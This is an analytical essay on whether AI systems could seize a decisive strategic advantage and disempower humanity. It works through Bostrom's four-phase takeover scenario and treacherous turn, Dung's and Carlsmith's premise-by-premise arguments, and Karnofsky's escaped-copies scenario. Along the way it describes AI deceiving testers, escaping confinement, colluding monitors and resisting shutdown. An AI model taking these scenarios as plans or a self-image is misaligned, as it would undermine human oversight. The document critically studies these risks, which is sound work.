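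Theft could shorten the gap further. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if well-resourced actors can steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, competitors may always be able to catch up, provided they are skilled enough to use and improve the stolen weights. Bostrom's reply to worries about copying is that a follower can fall too far behind to benefit, like a cyclist too far back for the riders ahead to shelter him from the wind. The leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. An AI system has no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe, but this protection starts only when the system no longer depends on human staff. A rival who steals the weights before then may not be far enough behind for Bostrom's reply to apply.

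### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every *d* weeks, a leader *L* weeks ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. The table gives this ratio for two illustrative leads.

| Capability doubles every | Lead of seven weeks | Lead of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Month | 3 times | 64 times |
| Two weeks | 11 times | About 8,000 times |
| Week | 128 times | About 67 million times |

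Faster progress can thus turn a barely noticeable lead into an enormous one. This reasoning underlies what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor to automate AI research could make even a small lead insurmountable.

But the ratio depends on *L* as well as *d*, and automation might shorten both. If research and imitation both ran ten times faster, a seven-week lead would become a five-day lead, the doubling time would fall from four months to twelve days, and the leader would still be only 1.3 times as capable. The dominance doctrine therefore holds only if automation speeds up discovery much more than it speeds up catching up. That may well happen if the leader keeps its methods secret, but it is less likely if competitors can steal the finished model.

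The formula also assumes that both projects grow at the same rate, which is false while only one of them has passed the crossover. Bostrom gives an example in which a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three months after it. The leader starts six months before its competitor, so it becomes strongly superintelligent three months before the competitor reaches the crossover. Although the two takeoffs overlap, Bostrom says the leader has a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable the other project.

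### Would the leader take over?

The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest thing to such an advantage in modern history, and it did not lead to a singleton. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could have outvoted the Soviet Union, and an arms race followed.

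Bostrom thinks an AI system might not share a human government's inhibitions about seizing power. People usually gain less from each additional resource, so few would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. They often follow rules or play social roles instead of maximising anything, and they hesitate to do something irreversible when they can't predict the result. A superintelligence might lack the first two inhibitions and could predict the results better. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty officials out of a hundred could seize power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the rest, so each of the sixty has a reason to respect the constitution. A single unified agent would not have this problem. Conquest in the 1940s would also have done unthinkable harm, but a leader that could disarm every other country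 without hurting anybody would find conquest far more tempting.

The contrast about internal conflict holds only if the system is one agent. A million copies that had drifted apart while doing different jobs might also have reason to fear one another. The point about cost doesn't depend on the psychology of AI systems, and a human government would be tempted for the same reason. *My Takeaways from AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that superintelligence would be a decisive strategic advantage, as nuclear weapons were, and that whoever got it first would have a strong incentive to use it, perhaps for a bloodless regime change.

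Bostrom's argument requires the AI system itself to prevail over everyone, including its makers. But a government that ruled the world with obedient AI systems would not disempower humanity in Bales's strict sense. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series on superintelligence, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and he worries that China might get it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that racing for such an advantage may be fundamentally flawed because advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own.

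Bostrom describes how this could happen in four phases:

1. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself but still relies on them for most of the work.
2. In the recursive self-improvement phase, it becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and its abilities soar.
3. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a long-term plan while hiding its abilities and goals. It may hack or talk its way out of confinement, earn money and buy computing power.
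4. In the overt implementation phase, it is strong enough not to need secrecy. It might kill humans to prevent them from interfering, or ignore them and cover the Earth with its own infrastructure.

He says the details are only illustrative, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any we could think of. He thinks one willing or deceived person might be enough to carry out the system's first instructions in the physical world. The system would also draw on what he calls superpowers, exceptional skills in areas such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and technological research. *Superintelligence 8*, another thread from the reading group, explains that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do in that area. So by the third phase, the scenario already assumes much of the advantage it is supposed to illustrate.

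The secrecy in the third phase is Bostrom's answer to the objection that engineers would test the system in a confined environment and release it only if it behaved well. A system with hostile goals would also behave well in the test, because that is how it would get out. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour the treacherous turn. If friendly and hostile systems would both pass a test, we learn very little from a pass about which kind we have. It seems too strong to conclude that no amount of good behaviour could ever reassure us, because a hostile system may be bad at pretending, especially while it is still weak, and people could catch it. Bostrom's argument requires the system to become good at deception before it gives itself away.

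A singleton with modest goals could still be harmful. Bostrom imagines an AI system that only has to make a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. He thinks it would stop only if its designers had given it a special kind of motivation or a reason to avoid large effects on the world.

### Capability and power

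The ratios in the table don't measure how many soldiers, factories or votes the leader has. Someone who finds security flaws 128 times as fast as anybody else can break into many computers, but that speed doesn't give them an army 128 times as large. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a more general objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size brought humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such gain. He asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them.

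A commenter in the same thread wonders whether humans are dominant because they pass on knowledge, rather than because of their general intelligence. This would also weaken the inference from intelligence to power, but it wouldn't necessarily be reassuring. Bostrom mentions that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their memories regularly, so that each would know whatever any other had learned in the last hour.

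In a comment on *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses a team with a billion-dollar budget that might need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He points out that even this increase would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion, while the world economy produced roughly eighty trillion in 2014. By this measure, our 128-fold advantage would put the team on the scale of a very large company, spending $128 billion a year, rather than a world government.

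Another participant had argued that the team wouldn't need to control half the economy, because controlling the major armies would be enough, and that it could steal what it didn't produce. Christiano replied that theft was more likely to go the other way. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so governments would probably confiscate a dominant firm's assets before it could seize theirs. The other thread had a similar exchange about an AI system that makes so much money on the stock market that it owns most of the world's assets. One participant answered that the world would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this. Such wealth depends on other people continuing to honour the system's claims to it.

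Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for racing to build superintelligence, says that a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine its ability to credibly threaten retaliation. If a rival has 1,000 warheads and the leader finds and destroys 99% of them, the rival can still destroy ten cities. So being far better at most military tasks doesn't guarantee dominance. *Against racing to AGI* likewise suggests that a decisive advantage may require a lead large enough to undermine deterrence, perhaps through new weapons or much better strategic decisions, and that such a lead is unlikely to come easily. It also describes a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so even a brilliant design helps little until somebody has built enough of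 them.

The strength of this objection depends partly on what an "advantage" has to achieve. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter definition than Bostrom's, requiring the leader to be able to counter every possible move by its opponents. A system that could conquer the world but would lose ten cities in the process fails this definition, but it might still meet Bostrom's, which requires only the ability to achieve domination. The prospect of losing the cities would still deter people who care about them, but it might not deter an AI system that doesn't.

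The objection is also weaker if the leader doesn't have to fight. Bostrom mentions a propaganda campaign so effective that most people in other countries would want to disarm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as open questions whether disinformation and persuasion could produce a decisive advantage without any physical or cyber attack, what such an advantage would look like, and how intelligent a system would have to be to get one. A commenter in *Superintelligence 7* might have said that a few months after the Spanish landed in Mexico, the Aztecs still had millions of people and the Spanish a few hundred.

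The commenter said that at least twice, under Cortés and Pizarro, a few hundred men with superior technology defeated a large empire. Others objected that the Spanish also benefited from disease, hostages and the large numbers of local rebels who joined them. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the system's advice.

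The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists what anyone proposing a particular route to domination should specify, including the materials and time it requires and the possible countermeasures. A cyberweapon requires only a computer, whereas a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. In Bostrom's example, the leader has three months before its competitor reaches the crossover. That might be enough for a hacking campaign, but it is very little time to build an army of drones.

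### Does a gradual takeoff rule it out?

Christiano agrees with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He describes an intermediate case in which a company's share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% because everyone realises that AI research capacity is worth far more than they had thought. He thinks this is fairly unlikely, and that better communication would make it even less likely.

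Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases the usual objection, whose proponents often cite Christiano. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that no single project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect progress to be continuous, as in the Industrial Revolution, and to spread through trade and theft, so that other projects will always be only slightly weaker than the leader and can form coalitions against it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that even a superintelligence might not have a decisive advantage, because AI systems just below its level may be able to resist it.

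Kokotajlo replies in a post for the research group AI Impacts, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. By a soft takeoff he means roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. A six-month lead would then equal five to fifty years of progress at the old pace. Five years is about the largest gap in Bostrom's table, and none of the gaps there produced a singleton. Fifty years separate the armies of 1895 from those of 1945. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speedup at the lower end of Kokotajlo's range.

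The leader also doesn't have to out-invent everyone else combined. If it reads what others publish and keeps its own discoveries secret, it has their innovations as well as its own. But this works only while the others keep publishing, and they would have good reason to stop once they saw what was happening.

Kokotajlo later withdrew part of his support for the post, writing in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed". He offered an improved version and adjusted his overall view. The conversion from six months to fifty years also has a weakness, since it assumes that the lead stays at six months while everything else speeds up. The Industrial Revolution doesn't favor his conclusion either. As he notes, it concentrated power in a few leading nations, but there were always several of them, and they kept one another in check. A gradual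 takeoff makes a decisive advantage less likely but still possible, and how likely it remains depends mostly on how well the leader can keep its secrets.

### Catastrophe without a decisive advantage

Kaj Sotala argues that a decisive strategic advantage is an unnecessarily strong assumption, because an AI system could cause a catastrophe without achieving world domination, for example by launching an attack that destroyed both humanity and itself. He therefore defines a major strategic advantage as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious harm to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths.

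Requiring only a major strategic advantage makes the argument easier to defend but its conclusion weaker. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and humanity recovered. A major strategic advantage leads to permanent disempowerment only if the resulting catastrophe kills everyone or leaves the survivors unable to regain control. In Sotala's example it does, but such an attack is harder to derive from instrumental convergence, which gives a system reasons to preserve itself, because the attack could destroy the system too. A system might still attack if it expected people to shut it down anyway, or if it could achieve its goal without surviving.

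### Removing the advantage

Bostrom's conclusion that one system takes permanent control depends entirely on premise 3, the decisive strategic advantage. Without it, the other premises give us a very capable system that may not care about people and has reason to acquire everything it can, but governments, companies and other AI systems can still stop it. Sotala's weaker premise would restore the argument for the cases that end in extinction. The other cases would need a different explanation of how humans lose power, such as several systems gaining power together.

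Much less depends on a fast takeoff. These numbers are invented, but they show the difference:

| Takeoff | Probability | Chance that someone gets a decisive advantage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Slow | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The total is 34.5%. If we rule out a fast takeoff and raise the other two probabilities in proportion, it falls only to about 28%, because most of the total came from moderate takeoffs. To reduce it much further, a critic would also have to argue that a lead of several months in a moderate takeoff rarely gives anyone the power to dominate the world. The evidence about theft, factories and nuclear retaliation is relevant to that claim.

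If we drop orthogonality (premise 5), the singleton might turn out to be benevolent. Humans would still have lost their influence over the future, but this might not be an existential catastrophe. If we drop instrumental convergence (premise 6), we lose the main reason to expect the system to seek control of the whole world, so premise 4 also becomes much harder to support.

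## Arguments that start from a system able to take over

Bostrom tries to explain how a system could become strong enough to rule the world. Other arguments assume a system that strong and address only whether somebody would build it and whether it would use its strength. Because they describe the system as having something close to a decisive strategic advantage, they don't have to explain how it got one, and they contain no separate step from power-seeking to human disempowerment.

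### Dung's five premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung published an unusually explicit argument of this kind in 2024:

1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, somebody will build it.
3. If somebody builds such AI, at least one such system will be misaligned, meaning that it doesn't try to do what its designers want.
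4. If a misaligned system is capable of disempowering humanity, at least one such system will also try.
5. If a misaligned system is capable of this and tries, humanity will permanently lose its power by 2100.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Dung suggests multiplying their probabilities. The result is a lower bound on the risk, because AI could also disempower humanity in other ways, for example if terrorists deliberately released a hostile system. He thinks extinction is the most likely form of permanent disempowerment.

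To support premise 1, Dung argues that humans dominate chimpanzees and other mammals because of our superior cognitive abilities, so AI systems that surpass us by enough could dominate us. He doesn't think this requires superintelligence. It might be enough for AI systems to surpass people in a few areas that bring power, such as hacking, military strategy or scientific research, because they also work faster than we do, never get tired and are easy to copy. As evidence that such systems are feasible by 2100, he points out that language models have kept improving as developers made them larger.

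Premise 2 could be true even if nobody wants an AI system that can take over. Companies and armies want the most capable AI they can get, and Dung expects that sooner or later such AI will be able to take over. He thinks a ban on these systems would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons, because only states can build nuclear weapons, the weapons do little for economic growth, and everyone agrees they are dangerous. Algorithms leak and computing gets cheaper, so many groups could eventually build an AI system able to take over.

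The number of builders also supports premise 3, because one failure among them is enough. Developers normally fix misbehaviour by trial and error, but they can't do that once a system has taken over.

Dung bases premise 4 on instrumental convergence. He expects a system to try to disempower humanity if it believes that it can, that this would be useful, and that the drawbacks are fairly small. Humans have done something similar to gorillas because they wanted the land, though few people wanted fewer gorillas.

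Dung calls premise 5 very close to a tautology, because he defines "capable" so that a system capable of something would succeed if it tried. His example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who might lose to you on purpose but would win if he tried. The premise could then fail only if a system built before 2100 succeeded after that date.

### What the other side has

Whether an AI system is able to disempower humanity depends on who would resist and with what, as well as on how capable the system is. Similarly, Magnus Carlsen would lose to you at chess if you could consult a chess program. Dung says that a sufficiently superior kind of being could disempower humanity "under normal conditions", but conditions during an attempted takeover might be far from normal.

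The step from trying to succeeding is therefore valid, but only if premise 1 means that we can build a system that would defeat everyone who opposed it, including people with AI systems of their own. Dung considers a weaker sense of "capable", in which a system only needs a non-negligible chance of success, and sets it aside because he wants to argue that AI will disempower humanity, not merely that it might. But his evidence supports the weaker sense better, because chimpanzees never had allies as clever as humans, while we might have AI allies as clever as the attacker.

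Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that by 2100 we can build AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and a 25% chance that such a system would overcome all resistance. Premise 1 then has a probability of 20%. A reader who takes "capable" in the weaker sense might give premise 1 a probability of 80%, accept premise 5 as a tautology, and estimate the risk to be four times as high.

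Having many builders also counts against premise 1. If fifty countries each have such a system, it is more likely that at least one is misaligned, but that one has forty-nine rivals. One critic told Dung that inventing a gun doesn't make you very powerful if everyone else can have one too, so the ability needed to take over the world rises as technology improves. Dung replied that every later system would still have to be safe, or the existing ones would have to stop it. He said this might work out but didn't seem very safe to him.

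He also lists four conditions that would have to hold for an aligned system to protect us. Aligning powerful AI must be relatively easy, lessons from weaker systems must carry over to it, the first group to build it must be responsible, and one of the first systems must be able to stop the others. He thinks it relatively unlikely that all four will hold. The condition about the first group matters most if the first capable system wins immediately. If several groups reach that level within weeks of each other, the responsible group doesn't have to be first.

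*My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies the point about defenders to the scenario in *AI 2027*, where an AI system kills most people with a biological weapon that spreads quietly. The response argues that if enough places sequenced viruses in real time, such a weapon could hardly spread worldwide undetected. It adds that the scenario has nanobots emerging by 2030, and that the technological progress this implies should also help people deploy defences quickly, even if government offices are slow today.

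This is a fair demand for consistency, because a scenario that gives the attacker the technology of 2030 should give it to the defender too. But detecting a virus doesn't cure the people infected, and people might need AI to build the defences. The sequencing machines wouldn't help much if people turned for help to the system that was planning the attack. So rivals and defenders reduce the chance of success without ruling it out, and supporting premise 1 requires an estimate of how much they reduce it.

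### Hundreds of millions of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky tries to show that AI could win even if no system were much cleverer than a person. He imagines that around 2036 a company develops one system that can do whatever a human can do when working remotely from a computer. He then uses estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Training the system takes about 10^30 calculations, and running it takes about 10^14 calculations per second. Therefore:

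10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power that created the system could thus run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. These comparisons are conservative in one respect, because the copies could run continuously, about 8,800 hours a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. The copies would therefore do the work of roughly 1.3 billion people. They could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

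The estimate depends on the ratio of the computation needed to train the system to the computation needed to run a copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computation and training took the same, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that his figure for running the system is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, but that using the central estimates for both would give more copies, because training would then take far more computation as well.

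Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they might first acquire a headquarters. They could do this by persuading or threatening people into renting property for them, or by faking the work a company expects while using its servers for something else. If the headquarters had dangerous enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. Restricting AI to a few copies might not help either, since a single escaped system could rent computers and copy itself. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions start fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win.

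All of this shows what a united population of AI systems could do. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he leaves why the systems would do so to other posts. He uses the same supposition to answer the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would balance one another. If the systems coordinate against humans, he says, all that matters is the total number and resources of each side.

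If half the copies sided with humanity, the attackers would face 150 million opponents as capable as themselves, as well as eight billion people who own the land, the power stations and nearly all the weapons. So the number of copies makes it much more believable that AI could defeat us without superintelligence, but only if most of the copies are on the same side.

### Winning by unknown means

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. They argue that we can predict that humanity would lose to such a system without being able to predict how, much as you can be sure that Magnus Carlsen would beat you at chess without knowing his moves.

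This argument is reasonable when the gap in ability is very large, and it answers the complaint that nobody has described a convincing method. But chess players start with the same pieces. Carlsen couldn't beat you with only a king, because a lone king can't deliver checkmate. A new AI system would start with few resources, so the prediction also depends on how much it could acquire before anyone noticed.

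*The Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a similar structure. One commenter reads it as claiming that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if people built it this decade. The commenter isn't sure that first having three years to work with systems of nearly human ability would change the conclusion. It might not, but three years is long enough to build some of the defences that an argument about whether a system is able to take over has to consider.

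Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that systems trained with today's methods could learn unintended goals and hide them until after deployment. They expect such systems to gain power at humanity's expense because many kinds of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, and because the systems would have a reason to disempower people, who would otherwise use their power to disable or correct them. They also expect highly intelligent agents to be effective at achieving their goals.

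That last claim plays the same role as "capable" in Dung's argument. It is nearly true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, as it does for Dung. But two agents with incompatible goals can't both succeed, however intelligent they are, just as two chess players can't both win. To infer that a misaligned system would prevail, we also need to know that nobody equally effective would oppose it.

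Ngo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that other AI systems would oppose one able to take over. If developers use copies of a model to monitor one another, two copies with similar misaligned goals might each see that the other's actions serve its own goals and not report them. They mention a possible early example of cooperation, in which GPT-4 wrote a working script that called another instance of itself as part of a plan to get internet access. This shows that a model can start a second copy of itself, but not that the two would conspire. They also suggest that AI assistants could take over by gradually acquiring the real authority in large organisations, or that a few systems could do so by inventing new weapons and getting control of the factories to make them.

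They conclude that deploying power-seeking systems would be an unacceptable risk, not that a takeover would happen. They hold this even if we can't forecast the systems' strategies, and they allow that people and aligned AI might keep misaligned systems in check. Their conclusion needs a much weaker premise about AI abilities than Dung's, since most people would find a 5% chance of losing everything unacceptable.

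### Some power or all of it

Even a system that could take over might have no motive to. Thorstad, who doubts that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, points out that misalignment can be slight. A system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow a government to get them to drink more. Dung's argument requires the system either to give far too little weight to humans losing power, or to value something else so much that its possible gains outweigh that loss.

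Thorstad thinks the known failures don't show this. In one, a simulated agent that was supposed to leave no tomatoes visibly dry put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any. He says many such cases involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to test drugs. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

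GPT-4o's reply is some evidence against Russell's example, in which the system takes an instruction too literally. It is weak evidence about a system's goals, because a system with bad goals and good judgement would give the same answer. Dung similarly distinguishes the ability to write good ethics papers from any motivation to act on them.

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain mathematical models, an ideal agent would prefer to keep its options open under most possible sets of rewards. Shutdown leaves it with only one option, so it would usually avoid being switched off. As a simplified example, if an agent can end up permanently in one of four states, including "off", and we assign four different rewards to them at random, "off" gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time.

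Thorstad replies by replacing "off" with a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep in various ways. With twelve of these and the three other states, the best reward falls on a sheep-counting state twelve times out of fifteen. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep forever, so the danger would be easy to remove. If we answer that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, then we can no longer learn much about what it would do by counting states. He adds that resisting shutdown is different from seeking control of humanity, and that training doesn't distribute values at random. For example, he could do many terrible things to an old lady crossing the street, but their number doesn't make it more likely that he would have grown up wanting to do one of them.

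In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the step from power-seeking to disempowerment against an objection from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. He says that whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. We should therefore compare seeking extreme power with seeking a moderate amount, and he argues that seeking extreme power generally isn't better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system could disempower humanity easily, so it would give up little by doing so, and that even slightly lowering the chance of interference would be useful. They also say that extreme power would help with many open-ended goals, which are much like Bales's broadly-scoped ones. A system that had found a better method could still seek power as well, just as people who drink enough water also look after their health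 in other ways.

How likely a takeover must be to succeed before a system should attempt it depends heavily on the system's goal. Take two examples with invented numbers, and assume that each system cares only about its goal and that a failed takeover leaves it with nothing. The first system has to keep a factory running for ten years. It has a 99% chance of doing so by ordinary means and a 99.9% chance if it rules the world, so it should attempt a takeover only if the takeover is more than about 99.1% likely to succeed. The second system wants as many factories as possible, and could own a thousand lawfully or a billion by ruling the world. It should attempt a takeover if the chance of success is better than one in a million.

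If we assume that both systems are able to take over, their chance of success is 100% and both should try. The claim that a system would lose little by taking over therefore relies on the assumption that it could do so, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make explicitly. Thorstad's objection still applies to the first system. It would gain less than one percentage point, so even a slight concern for people could stop it. The second would gain a million times as much, so a slight concern would probably not stop it.

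Critics also suggest that AI systems might follow a bundle of competing habits instead of maximising anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such systems could probably still plan, and that useful habits could include grabbing power. They concede that these systems, and systems with narrow goals, may be less drawn to extremes. They also say that if every theory about the motives of AI systems were wrong, we would be like people awaiting superintelligent aliens who might or might not come in peace. That uncertainty is a good reason to be afraid of building such AI systems, but it doesn't show that they would try to take over.

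### Removing "able to"

We can apply the removal test to Dung's argument by replacing "AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity" with "AI better than people at nearly all intellectual work".

| Premise | With "able to" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. We can build it | Requires a forecast of who would win a conflict | Requires only a forecast of AI progress |
| 2. Somebody will | Supported by commercial and military incentives | About the same |
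| 3. One system will be misaligned | One mistake could be final | People may survive a mistake and learn from it |
| 4. It will try to disempower humanity | Trying is nearly free | Trying is a gamble, which systems with modest goals may refuse |
| 5. It will succeed | True almost by definition | An open question |

Without the assumption that the systems are able to take over, the remaining claims are that somebody will probably build very capable systems, that some of them will be misaligned, and that some of those may seek power. These claims don't get from power-seeking to human disempowerment. The words "able to" contain that whole step, and they also supply part of the motive in premise 4, which is easy to overlook because that premise seems to be only about what AI systems want. Carlsmith's version avoids this by making the step a separate premise.

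The change weakens Ngo and colleagues' argument less, because their conclusion needs only a serious chance that misaligned systems would win. Karnofsky's argument about copies helps to show that there is such a chance. Dung's conclusion that humanity will lose would also require showing that most of the copies would take the same side, or that the side opposing humanity would win anyway.

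## Carlsmith's separate premise that power-seeking scales up

Carlsmith gives the scaling step its own probability, so readers who doubt it can say how likely they think it is. He allows that AI systems might seek power and do enormous damage but still fail to disempower humanity.

His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, business strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, and its plans realistically account for what it could gain from power over people and its surroundings. It can be much weaker than the superintelligence in Bostrom's argument, because it doesn't have to beat humans at everything.

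### Six premises and their probabilities

The premises concern the years up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith published these probabilities in April 2021, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that this and all earlier premises are true | Total if you treat this premise as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
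| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
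| 5. Some of this power-seeking scales, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The combined probability is about 5%. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit the premises, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. He considers the numbers very rough. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

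In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note didn't include new probabilities for the separate premises. If the whole increase had come from premise 5, its probability would have had to rise from 40% to at least 78%. He may well have changed several of the probabilities a little instead.

Carlsmith explains his 40% only briefly. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he sees a very big difference between that and the loss of all human power. But he also thinks a world where misaligned systems had already done that much damage would be in serious trouble. It might then respond effectively, but he finds this far from certain.

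### No particular takeoff

Besides the fast takeoff and the recursive self-improvement that Bostrom describes, Carlsmith lists three kinds of dramatic takeoff that people often run together with them:

- A discontinuous takeoff happens much faster than past trends would have suggested.
- A concentrated one leaves a single actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else.
- In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow explosively, at least for a while.

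These don't always occur together. For example, if every large company automated its research in the same two years, the change would be fast but not concentrated. Carlsmith thinks each of the five could matter, but says serious risks can arise without any of them, and his argument doesn't assume any.

Carlsmith also doesn't assume that one system will dominate the world. Humans would be disempowered if many AI systems of similar strength competed and bargained with one another without consulting us. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to their forests even though no person or institution rules the world and humans often fight each other.

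The comparison shows that rivalry among the strong doesn't have to protect the weak, but not that humans would be the weak ones. Carlsmith calls arguments from chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees, like the elephants in Davis's objection to Bostrom, never ruled over mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI systems.

Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous", whatever the speed of takeoff, if basically all of the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and these systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

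Premise 4 falls well short of this. Suppose that three of the hundred most capable systems seek power and together cause a trillion dollars of damage. Premise 4 is then true, but the other ninety-seven are still doing what people want, and some of them could help stop the three. Humanity's position becomes tenuous only if most of the ninety-seven also seek power, or if the three become far more capable than the rest. Premise 3 makes it more likely that the others will seek power, because if nobody can build a safe system that is also competitive, few of the leading systems will be safe.

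Whether power-seeking scales up depends on how much work people hand over to AI systems. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees intelligent enough to design vaccines and win elections for clients. They will do this work for the right reward, but they care mainly about things like food and entertainment, and would sometimes seize power to get more. In a pandemic, somebody would ask them for a vaccine despite the risk, and politicians who refused their help would lose to politicians who accepted it. The chimpanzees could gain a lot of influence before they took anything by force.

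### Warning shots

Weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them. So if AI systems tend to seek power, people will probably see some weak ones try and will probably stop them. Carlsmith calls these warning shots, and his examples include lying to people, breaking out of a closed environment and getting unauthorised access to resources. He would rather they happen early, when they are easier to contain and there is more time to work on the problem.

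Carlsmith thinks it is too optimistic to expect warning shots to be enough if AI improves gradually. He is responding to the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom he quotes as arguing in 2020 that people should notice the problem well before it became catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't continue with systems that kept failing this way.

One of Carlsmith's reasons is that people may notice a problem and fix only its symptoms. Suppose a model tells a hundred lies in a test, and its testers detect ninety. They train it not to tell those lies, and in the next test they detect none. They would get the same result whether the model had become honest or had learned to tell only the kinds of lie that they can't detect.

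More capable systems should also produce fewer warning shots whether or not they are aligned, because they are better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail. People might think that the problem was solved, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were stupid. In a footnote, Carlsmith adds that a system might learn that power is useful at about the same time as it learns to avoid getting caught. The period of open misbehaviour might then be very short, even if AI improved gradually in other respects.

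Even if everyone agreed that the systems were dangerous, some people would still use them because they thought the risk was lower than others did or because they wanted the profit. Their competitors would feel pressure to do the same. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote in 2021.

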